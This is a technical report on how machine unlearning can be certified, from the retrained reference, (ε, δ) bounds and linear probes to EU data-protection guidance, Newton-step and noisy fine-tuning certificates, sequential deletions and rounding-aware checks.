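# Certifying machine unlearning: what verification should cover beyond output indistinguishability

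## What machine unlearning promises and what a certificate is

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, without retraining the model from scratch. It is needed because a company can delete a record from its database and still run a model that learned from it. The record's effect remains in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy laws that let people withdraw their data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) describes how researchers have since stretched the term to cover copyrighted books, artistic styles, poisoned training data and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

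Anyone who claims that a model has unlearned something has to show it. A model can pass a check of its answers while its internal activations still carry the deleted information. A certificate would be stronger because it replaces the check with a proof, but researchers disagree about what the proof should cover.

### The forget set and the retrained reference

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on 100,000 photographs from its users, in ten classes such as dog, cat, fox and bicycle. The company later drops the fox class from its product and wants to remove foxes from the classifier. Some months later, a user named Anna withdraws the 200 photographs she uploaded. Most show her dog, and a few show her face.

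The photographs to be removed make up the forget set, S, and the rest of the training data D make up the retain set, D \ S. Unlearning is judged against the retrained reference, which is what the company would have got by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Training starts from random weights and takes the photographs in random order, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. The reference is therefore a distribution over weights, and definitions of unlearning compare it with the distribution that the unlearning algorithm produces.

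Unlearning is exact when the two distributions are the same. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition but takes about as much computation as the first training. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning verification, describes several exact methods that take less computation if the company plans ahead. In SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), the company splits the photographs into, say, twenty shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. If all of Anna's photographs are in one shard, the company can remove them by retraining one sub-model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. Photographs of foxes are in every shard, so SISA doesn't reduce the computation for removing them unless the company divided the data by class, as a variant named ARCANE does. Cao and Yang's method rewrites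 the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a few sums. To delete a record, the company subtracts its share from each sum and updates the model. This doesn't work for deep networks, because they can't be reduced to a few sums.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and accepts some gap from retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it in general form as keeping a chosen distance between the distributions produced by unlearning and retraining within a tolerance τ, for every training set and every forget set. The distance may compare weights or behaviour. A common choice bounds the gap with two parameters borrowed from differential privacy, ε and δ, and setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. An algorithm counts as certified unlearning if it comes with a proof of such a bound on its weights, which most approximate algorithms for deep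 networks lack.

None of this requires the model to get the forget set wrong. The retrained reference has trained on thousands of other dogs, so it will label most of Anna's dog pictures correctly, and the unlearned model should too. What has to go, as Triantafillou and colleagues explain, is only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. A memorisation score that Feldman defined in 2020 makes this precise for a single photograph x with label y:

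mem(x) = Pr[f(x) = y after training with x] − Pr[f(x) = y after training without x]

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose 98 per cent of classifiers get one of Anna's plain dog pictures right if they trained on it, and 97 per cent if they did not. The score is 0.01, so there is almost nothing to remove. Suppose she also uploaded a picture of her dog in a cat costume and tagged it "cat". If 95 per cent of classifiers reproduce her label when that picture is in the training data, and 5 per cent do when it is not, the score is 0.90 and unlearning should change the prediction. A classifier that got all 200 photographs wrong after unlearning would fail to match the reference, and its unusual errors might even show an observer whose data the company had removed.

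### Records, concepts and capabilities

Anna's withdrawal concerns particular records, and the fox request concerns a concept. Developers of language models often want a third thing, a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen. People call all three "unlearning", but the differences matter because a proof of unlearning needs a reference to compare the model with.

Anna's forget set is complete by definition, because it is whatever she uploaded. The forget set for a concept may be only a sample. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore define a larger set, S_full, that contains every training example of the concept. The reference is then a model trained on D \ S_full, even if the company could supply only S. For foxes, the company can find S from the photographs' labels, but S_full also contains pictures nobody has listed, such as one labeled "bicycle" in which a fox crosses the road behind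 the bicycle.

A dangerous capability has no such list of records. On WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, unlearning counts as successful if the model's accuracy falls. Yoon and colleagues object that this goal does not correspond to any well-defined part of the training data, and that somebody has to choose where it ends. For example, somebody has to decide whether the model should withhold only step-by-step weapons instructions or the relevant chemistry too, which is a policy decision that retraining cannot settle. A model that never trained on a weapons manual might also piece the instructions together from textbooks, so even perfect removal of records could leave the capability in place.

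The opposite mistake is to remove the answers and leave the skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who must remove the influence of unauthorised worked solutions to mathematical problems from a trained model. Afterwards the model fails on those problems but still solves hard mathematics of the same kind. If the retrained reference solves such problems as well, the skill may stay. Otherwise the solutions still influence the model, and the skill must be removed too.

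Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for removing records, while Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve it for removing concepts and call the removal of records "untraining". *Revisiting the Past* (2025) distinguishes data-level from concept-level unlearning. Whichever terms are used, a proof of closeness to retraining on D \ S covers Anna's request, covers the fox example only to the extent that S is complete, and does not apply to the pathogen example.

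### Inside the network

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and we can split it in two at any layer. The feature extractor h turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, and the prediction head g turns those numbers into an answer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The list h(x), perhaps 512 numbers long, is the representation of x at that layer. In the simplest case, the head is a single linear step that computes a score w_k · h(x) + b_k for each class k, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Language models can be split in the same way, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) calls the two parts the backbone and the decoder.

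A trivial change can make a model appear to forget. Suppose the company lowers b_fox by a million. The model no longer labels any photograph "fox", so its accuracy on the fox photographs drops to zero. But the weights in h haven't changed, so h still produces the same representation of every fox.

A linear probe would expose the trick. To build one, an auditor runs fox photographs and other photographs through h and fits a linear classifier to separate the resulting representations. If the probe also succeeds on new photographs, the representations carry the distinction in a linearly readable form. The probe works exactly as well after the edit to b_fox as before it. But a successful probe does not by itself prove that unlearning failed, because a network that learned about fur and ears from dogs and cats may separate foxes without ever having trained on one. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*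 (2026) reports that the forgotten class stays linearly separable even in a model trained on the retain set alone. Residual information therefore means what the unlearned model holds about the forget set beyond what the retrained reference holds.

Membership inference is the corresponding tool for single records. An attacker uses it to guess whether a given photograph was in the training data, usually from the model's confidence. Models tend to give the correct label a higher probability on photographs they trained on, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the probability passes some threshold. The retrained reference never had Anna's photographs, so an attack on it should do no better on hers than on similar photographs from strangers. Good unlearning reduces the attack's success to that level. Most attacks read the confidence from the final answer g(h(x)), but an attacker who can see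 h(x) may use that instead.

### Certificates and tests

A certificate is a proved statement about an algorithm or a model. For an algorithm, the statement might be that for every training set and every forget set, the distribution of the resulting weights is within ε and δ of the distribution that retraining would produce. For a model, it might be that on queries from a stated population, this model gives a forbidden answer less than once in a thousand times. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues for guarantees on what the deployed model returns rather than on its weights.

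A test provides evidence about one model by attacking or measuring it and comparing the result with the retrained reference, if there is one. If an attack recovers Anna's photographs from the classifier but fails against the reference, it refutes the company's claim. If it fails on both, a different attack might still succeed. Certificates also have limits, because the proof relies on assumptions that the real network may not meet, and a theorem about an algorithm covers a particular model only if the company ran that algorithm on it.

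*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) notes that practice has relied on tests, traditionally forget-set accuracy and membership inference. How much such a test can show depends a good deal on whether it compares the unlearned model with the reference, a retrained model. TOFU, a language-model benchmark with questions about fictitious authors, makes this comparison. For each question, it computes a truth ratio, the probability the model gives to the correct answer relative to incorrect ones, and then uses a statistical two-sample test to compare the two models' ratios. Finding no difference supports indistinguishability only as far as the sample was large enough to detect one. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted every failure to reproduce the answer as success.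 A model that refuses every question scores very well this way, even though a retrained model would have given some partly correct answers.

### Who can see what

What a person can verify depends on what they can access. Xue and colleagues sort verification methods into behavioural ones, which use the model's responses, and parametric ones, which use its weights or quantities computed from them. This report uses a finer division.

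| Access | Who typically has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The public; a regulator working through the public interface | Reading labels, probabilities or text; membership inference on outputs |
| Activations | An outside auditor, by agreement with the developer | Recording representations; training linear probes |
| Weights | The developer; anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Both of the above, plus changing the model, for example in a relearning test |
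| Training records | Usually the developer alone | Training the retrained reference; checking that the forget set is complete |

In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains the model further and measures how fast the forgotten knowledge returns, compared with how fast a model without that knowledge learns it for the first time. The tester needs access to the weights, or at least to a service that lets customers train the model further.

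Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, so they can also send it queries and read its activations. Access to the weights does not include the training records, however. An outsider who downloads the company's classifier can probe every layer but has no retrained reference for comparison, so on their own they can find information about foxes but cannot tell how much of it is residual. Access also determines which remedies work. An output filter that blocks the word "fox" works against people who can only send queries, but someone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

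### Two meanings of "output"

The word "output" in "output indistinguishability" means one thing in the theory of unlearning and another in most audits. In the theory, the output is the weights that the unlearning algorithm returns. Triantafillou and colleagues formally define the "output space" as the space of model parameters, and *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation framework, likewise defines exact unlearning on the distribution of the parameters. In most audits, the output is what the model returns to a query, such as a label, a set of probabilities, or a passage of text. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses this sense when it defines "output forgetting" as a match between the predictions of the unlearned and the retrained model on both the forget set and the retain set.

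It is safest to use "output" only for answers to queries and to call the algorithm's result "the weights". Output indistinguishability then means that nobody can statistically distinguish the unlearned model's answers from those of the retrained reference.

Indistinguishable weights are a stronger property than indistinguishable predictions. Predictions and representations are both computed from the weights, so anyone who could tell the unlearned model's predictions or representations from the retrained model's could also tell the weights apart. Indistinguishable predictions, however, do not guarantee indistinguishable representations or weights. If the head gives zero weight to some of the numbers in h(x), two networks can agree on every query while their representations differ in those numbers.

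*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* nevertheless argues that even certified indistinguishability from a retrained model does not guarantee anything about output behaviour, because small changes in the weights can cause large changes in the outputs. This is correct for a certificate that only bounds the distance between two weight vectors, but wrong for one that guarantees closeness in distribution, because that guarantee also applies to the predictions, with the same ε and δ. However, closeness in distribution does not ensure that the retrained model itself behaves well. That is a fair objection from someone worried about harmful answers, but it doesn't matter to Anna, who only wants her photographs removed.

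### What European law requires

Anna's claim would rest on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. For example, the person may have withdrawn consent, with no other legal ground for processing, or the organisation may no longer need the data for its purpose or may have processed it unlawfully. Exceptions protect freedom of expression, legal claims and, within limits, scientific research. The article does not mention models or weights. If it applies, the company clearly has to delete Anna's photographs from its files. Whether it also has to change the classifier depends on whether the classifier still contains personal data.

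The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across countries, took up that question at the request of the Irish authority. The board wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Both assessments cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

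The board's definition of extraction includes deducing data from the model itself with little or no use of the query interface, and the board wants authorities to consider direct access to the model. An audit of predictions alone therefore does not meet the standard. The board notes that measures applied to outputs may make personal data harder to obtain by querying without affecting the risk of direct extraction. It allows different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can access. It also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

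Unlearning is a small part of the opinion. The board lists it among the techniques a developer might assess when people complain that a model has reproduced their data. If a developer trained on data unlawfully, authorities may fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model. In judging proportionality, they may consider whether retraining would repair the breach.

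In February 2026 the EDPB adopted a report on how organisations apply Article 17. According to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*, 32 authorities and 764 organisations took part, and some of the organisations were anonymising data instead of deleting them. Two sets of draft guidelines relevant to unlearning followed on 7 July 2026.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) suggest a way to check whether an inference about a person, say John Smith, draws on his data. The data product used for the inference is produced twice, once from the full dataset D and once from a copy D′ without his records. If the inference works equally well from both, it comes from knowledge about the population at large and does not count against anonymity. This comparison has the same form as the comparison with the retrained reference in the unlearning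 literature. The draft explicitly applies its inference criterion to AI models and treats membership inference as a possible threat to anonymity. But the board adds that the draft gives no guidance on legal provisions that mandate erasure, so the comparison is part of the test for anonymity, not an interpretation of Article 17.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) come closer to the question of certificates, though only for sensitive data, such as health information, that a developer collected unintentionally. If such data appear in a model's outputs, the draft says the developer should block them immediately, for example with stronger filters, and consider unlearning in the longer term. It adds that if unlearning algorithms come to "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model", they may offer an alternative to output filters or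 retraining. That sentence does not specify what such a guarantee would consist of. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

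## The view that the weights should be certified

A guarantee of deletion could be a theorem about the distribution of the weights. Supporters of this view start with the weights because these determine everything else about a model, including its activations.

### What epsilon and delta mean

Let U stand for the random weights after unlearning and R for those after retraining on the retain set. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if two inequalities hold for every training set, every forget set and every collection T of possible weights:

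Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

Ginart and colleagues proposed this comparison in 2019. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) used it to certify deletion from linear models. In 2021 Sekhari and colleagues changed the reference, R, to what the unlearning algorithm returns when it starts from a retrained model and has nothing to delete. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) adopts this version. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) covers both versions by requiring only that R come from some algorithm that never sees the forget set.

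Most certified algorithms add noise to the weights, and in Sekhari and colleagues' version the retrained models get the same noise. An auditor who compares the unlearned model with noise-free retrained models may therefore see a difference unrelated to Anna.

The inequalities limit every possible statistical test. Suppose a regulator has a test that flags a model as still containing Anna's photographs, and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of retrained models. Let T be the set of weights it flags. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the first inequality limits the share of unlearned models that the test flags to 2.718 × 0.05 + 0.00001, or about 13.6 per cent. This limit holds for any test design and any amount of computing power.

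Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian certified unlearning in high dimensions*, treat certification as this kind of hypothesis test. For a false-alarm rate a, the lowest miss rate that (ε, δ) permits is the largest of 0, 1 − δ − e^ε·a and e^−ε·(1 − δ − a). The highest possible detection rate, which is one minus this miss rate, rises quickly with ε. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it is 5.5 per cent for ε = 0.1, 37 per cent for ε = 2 and 95 per cent for ε = 3, where the guarantee is very weak.

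### Why the bound reaches every layer

Suppose an auditor runs one of Anna's photographs, x, through the classifier and records the representation at some layer. Once x is fixed, the representation depends only on the weights w, so we can write it as h(x; w). Let B be any collection of representations that the auditor would find suspicious, and let T be the collection of weights for which h(x; w) falls in B. Then

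Pr[h(x; U) ∈ B] = Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[h(x; R) ∈ B] + δ

and the second inequality carries over in the same way. Researchers in differential privacy call this property post-processing: no computation on the weights can make the two cases easier to tell apart.

The derivation doesn't depend on the layer or the number of photographs the auditor uses. If the auditor records every layer's activations on thousands of photographs and trains a linear probe on them, the probe's accuracy is still a function of the weights and the auditor's own data, so the same bound holds. It also holds for a relearning test on data the tester chose. A hundred such measurements on the same model are together one function of its weights, so they don't weaken the guarantee. The bound holds even if the auditor knows every photograph in the training set and the forget set, because the inequalities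 hold for each pair of these sets separately.

If a probe identifies Anna's photographs with more than 90 per cent accuracy in 5 per cent of retrained models, it can do so in at most 13.6 per cent of unlearned models when the weights are certified at ε = 1. The objection that certificates ignore internal states therefore does not apply to a true certificate on the weights, though it does apply to guarantees that cover only a model's outputs and to the many algorithms without a proof.

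### What the bound leaves out

The inequalities describe an algorithm, but the company deploys the weights from one run. An algorithm that retrains from scratch, but returns the original weights once in 100,000 runs, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. If the company gets that run, it is still using the old model, and the certificate remains true. Some theorems also exclude a few training sets. Pandey and colleagues prove their bound for all but a small share of the datasets that their assumed distribution could produce.

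The inequalities also cover the new weights only in isolation. If a rival downloads the classifier before Anna's request and again afterwards, the differences between the two files may reveal whose photographs the company removed, even if it retrained perfectly. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) points out that standard deletion guarantees don't protect against such an observer, and cites a successful membership inference attack of this kind on SISA. Its algorithm adds fresh noise to every published model, so a pair of models from before and after a deletion is still differentially private, with ε and δ doubled. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) excludes these attacks, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. That may be legally correct, but Anna could still be exposed to such attacks if the company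 released the original weights openly.

A third gap concerns what the company keeps. The simple algorithm in *Descent-to-Delete* illustrates this gap. It applies to a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upwards by at least α in every direction. Removing one of n records moves that minimum by at most 2L/(αn), where L is the steepest slope that any record's loss can have. The company therefore starts from the old weights and runs gradient descent on the retain set, with each step shrinking the distance to the new minimum by a constant factor. It then adds enough Gaussian noise to hide the remaining distance and publishes the result.

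The company would like to start the next deletion from the weights it had before adding the noise. Neel and colleagues allow this and call the saved weights a secret state. Only the published weights have to satisfy the inequalities. They call an unlearning algorithm "perfect" if it needs no secret state and can start each update from the noisy weights it last published. For strongly convex losses, a perfect algorithm is as accurate as one with a secret state, up to constant factors, if the company takes enough gradient steps per deletion to recover from the noise. Without strong convexity, their techniques don't seem to give perfect unlearning with useful parameters.

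With a secret state, the post-processing argument covers the activations of the published model but not those of the copy on the company's servers, so it does not limit what an employee or a thief could learn by probing that copy. The secret state can also leak through later releases. Chourasia and Shah prove that for every ε above zero, there is an algorithm that satisfies the guarantee for each release but still reveals the deleted record to someone who observes enough releases, because each one leaks a little information without breaking the bound. Their example is a theoretical construction, not a system in use, but it shows that the guarantee alone does not rule out such leaks.

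### When deletion requests react to the model

The standard guarantee also assumes that people decide what to delete without looking at the model. In practice, they may respond to what it reveals. If researchers show that a classifier leaks photographs of some minority, many members of that minority may ask for deletion. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee can fail when requests depend on the model. It gives sequences of requests for which methods with perfect guarantees for requests fixed in advance produce models far from those that retraining would produce. Its remedy uses differential privacy to hide the algorithm's random choices from the people making requests.

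Chourasia and Shah go further and argue that closeness to retraining is the wrong target. In their example, the model is the sum of the records. The records are either −2, −1 and 2, which sum to −1, or −2, 1 and 2, which sum to 1. A company publishes the sum. If it is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion; otherwise everyone with a positive record does. The company then retrains from scratch on the remaining records. Only one record remains, so the new model is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who sees only the new model, and knows how people react to the published sum, can tell whether the deleted records included −1 or 1.

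Here ε and δ are both zero, and the unlearned model holds no residual information because it equals the retrained reference. But the deleted record has still affected the retain set, through other people's choices. Chourasia and Shah generalise the example to single deletions. Their adversary uses one later release to identify a record deleted at the tenth request, with a probability above 99 per cent.

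They propose to compare the unlearned weights with those from a process that never saw the deleted record or any request it influenced. They also forbid secret states. When people can choose their requests after seeing earlier models, meeting this standard requires the company to protect the remaining records as well as the deleted ones, and they prove that some such protection is unavoidable. If the algorithm meets a bound of ε₁ for requests fixed in advance and keeps the remaining records private to within ε₂, the bound becomes ε₁ + p·ε₂ for requests from people who have seen p earlier models. They measure these quantities with Rényi divergence, which is related to the ε above. This is a demanding standard for a company that only wanted to honour one request. Still, the objection counts against any certificate that uses the retrained reference, including one for representations or outputs.

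### The Newton step for logistic regression

The best-understood certificates are for models much simpler than a deep network. Suppose the company uses a frozen feature extractor that never trained on its users' photographs, and trains only a final dog-or-cat classifier on top. Photograph i has the representation x_i and the label y_i, which is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. Regularised logistic regression minimises

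F(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i · w·x_i)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights and makes F strongly convex, so F has a single minimiser w*, where its gradient is zero.

Now Anna withdraws her photographs. Let F_r be the same loss without her terms. The full gradient is zero at w*, so the gradient of F_r there is just the sum of her records' gradients with the sign reversed. The company also computes H, the matrix of second derivatives of F_r at w*, which describes how the loss curves. The Newton step treats F_r as an exact quadratic bowl and jumps to its lowest point:

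w⁻ = w* − H⁻¹ ∇F_r(w*)

If the loss were squared error instead of logistic, F_r would be quadratic and the step would land exactly on the retrained weights, as *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) notes. But the curvature of the logistic loss changes over the course of the step, so the step lands slightly off and the gradient of F_r at w⁻ is not quite zero. According to *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, this leftover gradient reveals information about the deleted record.

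Noise hides it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues add a random term to the loss before training, so that retrained models have random leftover gradients too. Others add Gaussian noise to the weights after the step. If Δ is a proved upper limit on the distance between w⁻ and the retrained weights, Basaran and colleagues give each weight noise with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ, so the certified model's accuracy depends on how small a Δ the company can prove. For a loss averaged over n records, Basaran and colleagues' limit reduces to 2CLk²/(α³n²) when the company still has its training data. The number of deleted records is k, C limits how fast the curvature can change, and L and α are the steepest slope and the least curvature, as before. Deleting 200 photographs instead of one multiplies the limit by 40,000, and halving α multiplies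 it by eight.

Basaran and colleagues extend the method to companies that no longer have the training data. The company estimates the curvature from a substitute dataset and adds more noise if that dataset differs more from the original. The proof requires the exact statistical distance between the two datasets, but in practice the company has to estimate it, which weakens the guarantee.

The number of steps the method needs depends on the size of the model and the exact form of the certificate. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), Zou, Auddy and colleagues concluded that when a model has about as many weights as records, at least two Newton steps are necessary to certify it and keep it accurate. Pandey and colleagues showed that one step is enough with Gaussian noise and a version of the guarantee designed for it. On film reviews, with 3,161 weights and 1,579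 records, their version kept the model's errors closer to those of a retrained model than the (ε, δ) version did. On handwritten digits, with 784 weights and 1,200 records, there was little difference.

Removing a whole class is harder than removing scattered records. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that Newton methods work best when the forget set resembles the rest of the data. If the company removes users from one country or photographs of one class together, the retrained weights are further from the original ones, the quadratic approximation is worse and the company has to add more noise. In their experiment with a small image network, the accuracy lost relative to retraining grew with the shift in the data. They replace the single jump with several shorter steps, each restricted to a region where the approximation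 is reliable. The fox request is an extreme case, so a method that removes Anna's photographs with little loss of accuracy may lose a good deal when it removes the foxes.

### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

A deep network has many minima, so the Newton argument doesn't carry over directly. Some methods add a term to H that makes the loss behave locally like a convex one, but their proofs need constants that nobody can easily compute for a real network. Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss altogether. Their method works as follows:

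1. Shrink the trained weights, if necessary, so that the whole weight vector has length at most C₀.
2. Compute a gradient on a batch from the retain set and shrink it to length at most C₁.
3. Take a step of size η along this gradient, optionally pulling the weights towards zero as well, and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proof gives the required ε and δ, then fine-tune normally on the retain set.

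The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a retrained model. After step 1 the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Neither run uses the forget set from then on, so that initial gap is the only way in which Anna's photographs can matter. The noise gradually hides the gap, and the limit on gradients prevents the two runs from drifting apart faster than the noise can cover. Without the pull towards zero, T repetitions require a noise variance of

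σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁ηT)² / (ε²T)

More repetitions allow less noise per step, up to T = C₀/(ηC₁), after which the variance rises again. The final fine-tuning needs no noise, because it is post-processing.

Adding all the noise at once would be much cruder, because at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the standard formula gives each weight noise nearly ten times the maximum length of the whole weight vector.

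Even the gradual version does great damage at first: in one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, thirty noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero. Normal fine-tuning then overtook retraining from scratch within about one pass through the data. Koloskova and colleagues infer that useful knowledge survived the noise, which the certificate permits if the knowledge comes from the retain set. But with the settings they report, the pull towards zero halves the weights at every step, so only about a billionth of each original weight's value carries over directly. Part of the gain may come from a convenient starting point rather than from surviving knowledge.

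The networks in the main experiments were tiny, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random tenth of the data. To reach 40 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the certified method needed 10 passes through the data and retraining needed 18. To reach 50 per cent, they needed 23 and 30. The gap shrinks as the accuracy target rises, and 50 per cent is a low target.

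Koloskova and colleagues then tested the method on a larger network, a ResNet-18 with a new three-layer head on top of a frozen feature extractor that had been trained on public images. The method reached 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, 10 per cent faster than retraining the head. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 60 per cent in 32 passes, against 34 for retraining. Training the head with differential privacy from the start, the main alternative, never got above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

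The certificate covers this whole larger network, but only because the frozen layers were never trained on the forget set. If the company had trained its feature extractor on Anna's photographs, certifying the head would not cover the layers below. The company would have to add noise to those layers too, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the noise becomes harder to tolerate as the number of weights grows. Their experiments do not show this kind of certificate working on a large language model, which would be several orders of magnitude larger than the networks they tested.

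### Errors over many deletions

A company with many users will receive a stream of deletion requests. Each update starts from weights that are already slightly wrong, so errors may accumulate. Certifying each release separately also doesn't certify the whole series, because someone who collects the releases can combine what they reveal.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how many Newton steps per deletion keep both problems under control. The number depends on whether the company keeps a secret state and on whether the certificate covers releases one by one or all together.

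| What the company keeps | What the certificate covers | Newton steps per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free weights, in secret | Each release separately | 1 |
| Noise-free weights, in secret | All releases together | 2 |
| Published weights only | Each release separately | 2 |
| Published weights only | All releases together | 3 |

With these numbers of steps, the loss of accuracy relative to retraining tends to zero as the dataset grows, even if the company eventually deletes a fixed share of its records. Shang and colleagues also show that fewer steps are not enough in the worst case. Covering all releases together requires noise that grows with the square root of their number, so for the same closeness to retraining, each of 300 releases needs about 17 times as much noise as a single release would. The extra Newton steps compensate by bringing the weights closer to the retrained weights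 before the company adds the noise.

In an experiment with 1,200 records and 300 weights, Shang and colleagues deleted 300 records one after another, keeping only the published weights, with a guarantee that covered all releases together. At the last deletion, the starting weights' distance from the retrained weights was on average 3,347 times the target tolerance. One Newton step reduced this to 139 times, and the final weights were well inside the tolerance. In a separate test, the method used less than a hundredth of the computation of gradient descent.

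The theorems assume a convex loss, normally distributed features and an order of deletion that doesn't depend on the data. Shang and colleagues don't cover non-convex models or deletion requests that depend on earlier releases, which they leave to future work.

### Certifying the file itself

All these proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ExecCert, a system that checks the rounded weights just before the company releases them. Proofs that a company ran a particular procedure wouldn't catch rounding errors, which can accumulate even when the procedure is right.

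ExecCert can verify the condition that an existing method's certificate relies on, or it can directly bound the distance between the weights in the file and the retrained weights. The second check is easiest to see in ridge regression, where the retrained weights θ solve a linear equation Hθ = B. The company has candidate weights θ′ and an approximate inverse P of H. If P·H differs from the identity matrix by at most d, with d below 1, and P(B − Hθ′) has length at most r, then θ′ is at most r/(1 − d) from θ. ExecCert calculates this bound without computing θ, and it rounds every intermediate bound in the cautious direction so that rounding errors can't invalidate the result.

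The company doesn't have the exact H and B. Each time it deletes a record, it subtracts that record's contribution from stored copies, and the copies drift from the true values. A candidate can therefore solve the stored equation perfectly and still be too far from the weights that retraining would produce. Zhao and colleagues tested 9,000 candidates computed from copies stored as 32-bit numbers, with a permitted relative error of 0.1 per cent. Checking against the stored equation approved 1,703 candidates outside the tolerance. ExecCert approved none of these, but at first it approved only 4,838 of the 7,293 candidates within the tolerance. With 64-bit copies, all 9,000 candidates were within the tolerance and ExecCert approved them all.

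The format of the released file can also make a certificate impossible. In one test, no weights in BF16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, could meet the tolerance, but weights in another 16-bit format could. When Zhao and colleagues applied ExecCert to the Newton method of Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, strict accounting for rounding meant the company had to retrain up to four requests earlier, out of roughly 250.

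ExecCert partly closes the gap between certifying an algorithm and certifying a file, because it bounds the error of the particular weights that the company is about to release. Zhao and colleagues ran it on top of a frozen language model with three billion weights, but certified only a linear head with 3,073 weights. The check works for such heads because retraining them always leads to the same weights. Retraining a deep network gives different weights every time, so the distance from one file to one retrained model would be weak evidence of what the file still holds.

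## The view that outputs are what matters

The certificates for weights described so far cover only small networks or small parts of large ones, and most people who want to check a model never see its weights. Ribero (2026) writes in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that auditors often have no access to a model's internal workings or original training data, so they have to query it and analyse the answers. They can test a claim about outputs this way, but would have to take a theorem about the weights on trust.

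Outputs are also where the harm happens, since a stranger who learns something private about someone from a model learns it from an answer. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay compare a model that never trained on a person's data but may still reveal private facts about them with one that did train on the data but comes with a guarantee that it won't reveal those facts. They prefer the second, and most people who fear exposure probably would too.

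Activations, by contrast, are hard to interpret. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that an auditor can learn little about the risk to users from internal states without also looking at outputs. This argument may be getting weaker. Anthropic researchers found in November 2026 that single neurons rarely serve two purposes and are easier to understand than expected, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. But even if an auditor knew what every neuron did, Anna would still want to know whether anyone could get her face out of the model.

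### Objections to retraining as the standard

Alkhatib and colleagues' first objection to closeness to retraining is that two models with similar weights can behave very differently. They flipped the signs of randomly chosen first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This moved the whole weight vector by less than 2 per cent of its length, but accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points. A large network's weights can also move a long way in some directions without changing its answers. These problems affect only certificates that bound the distance between weight vectors.

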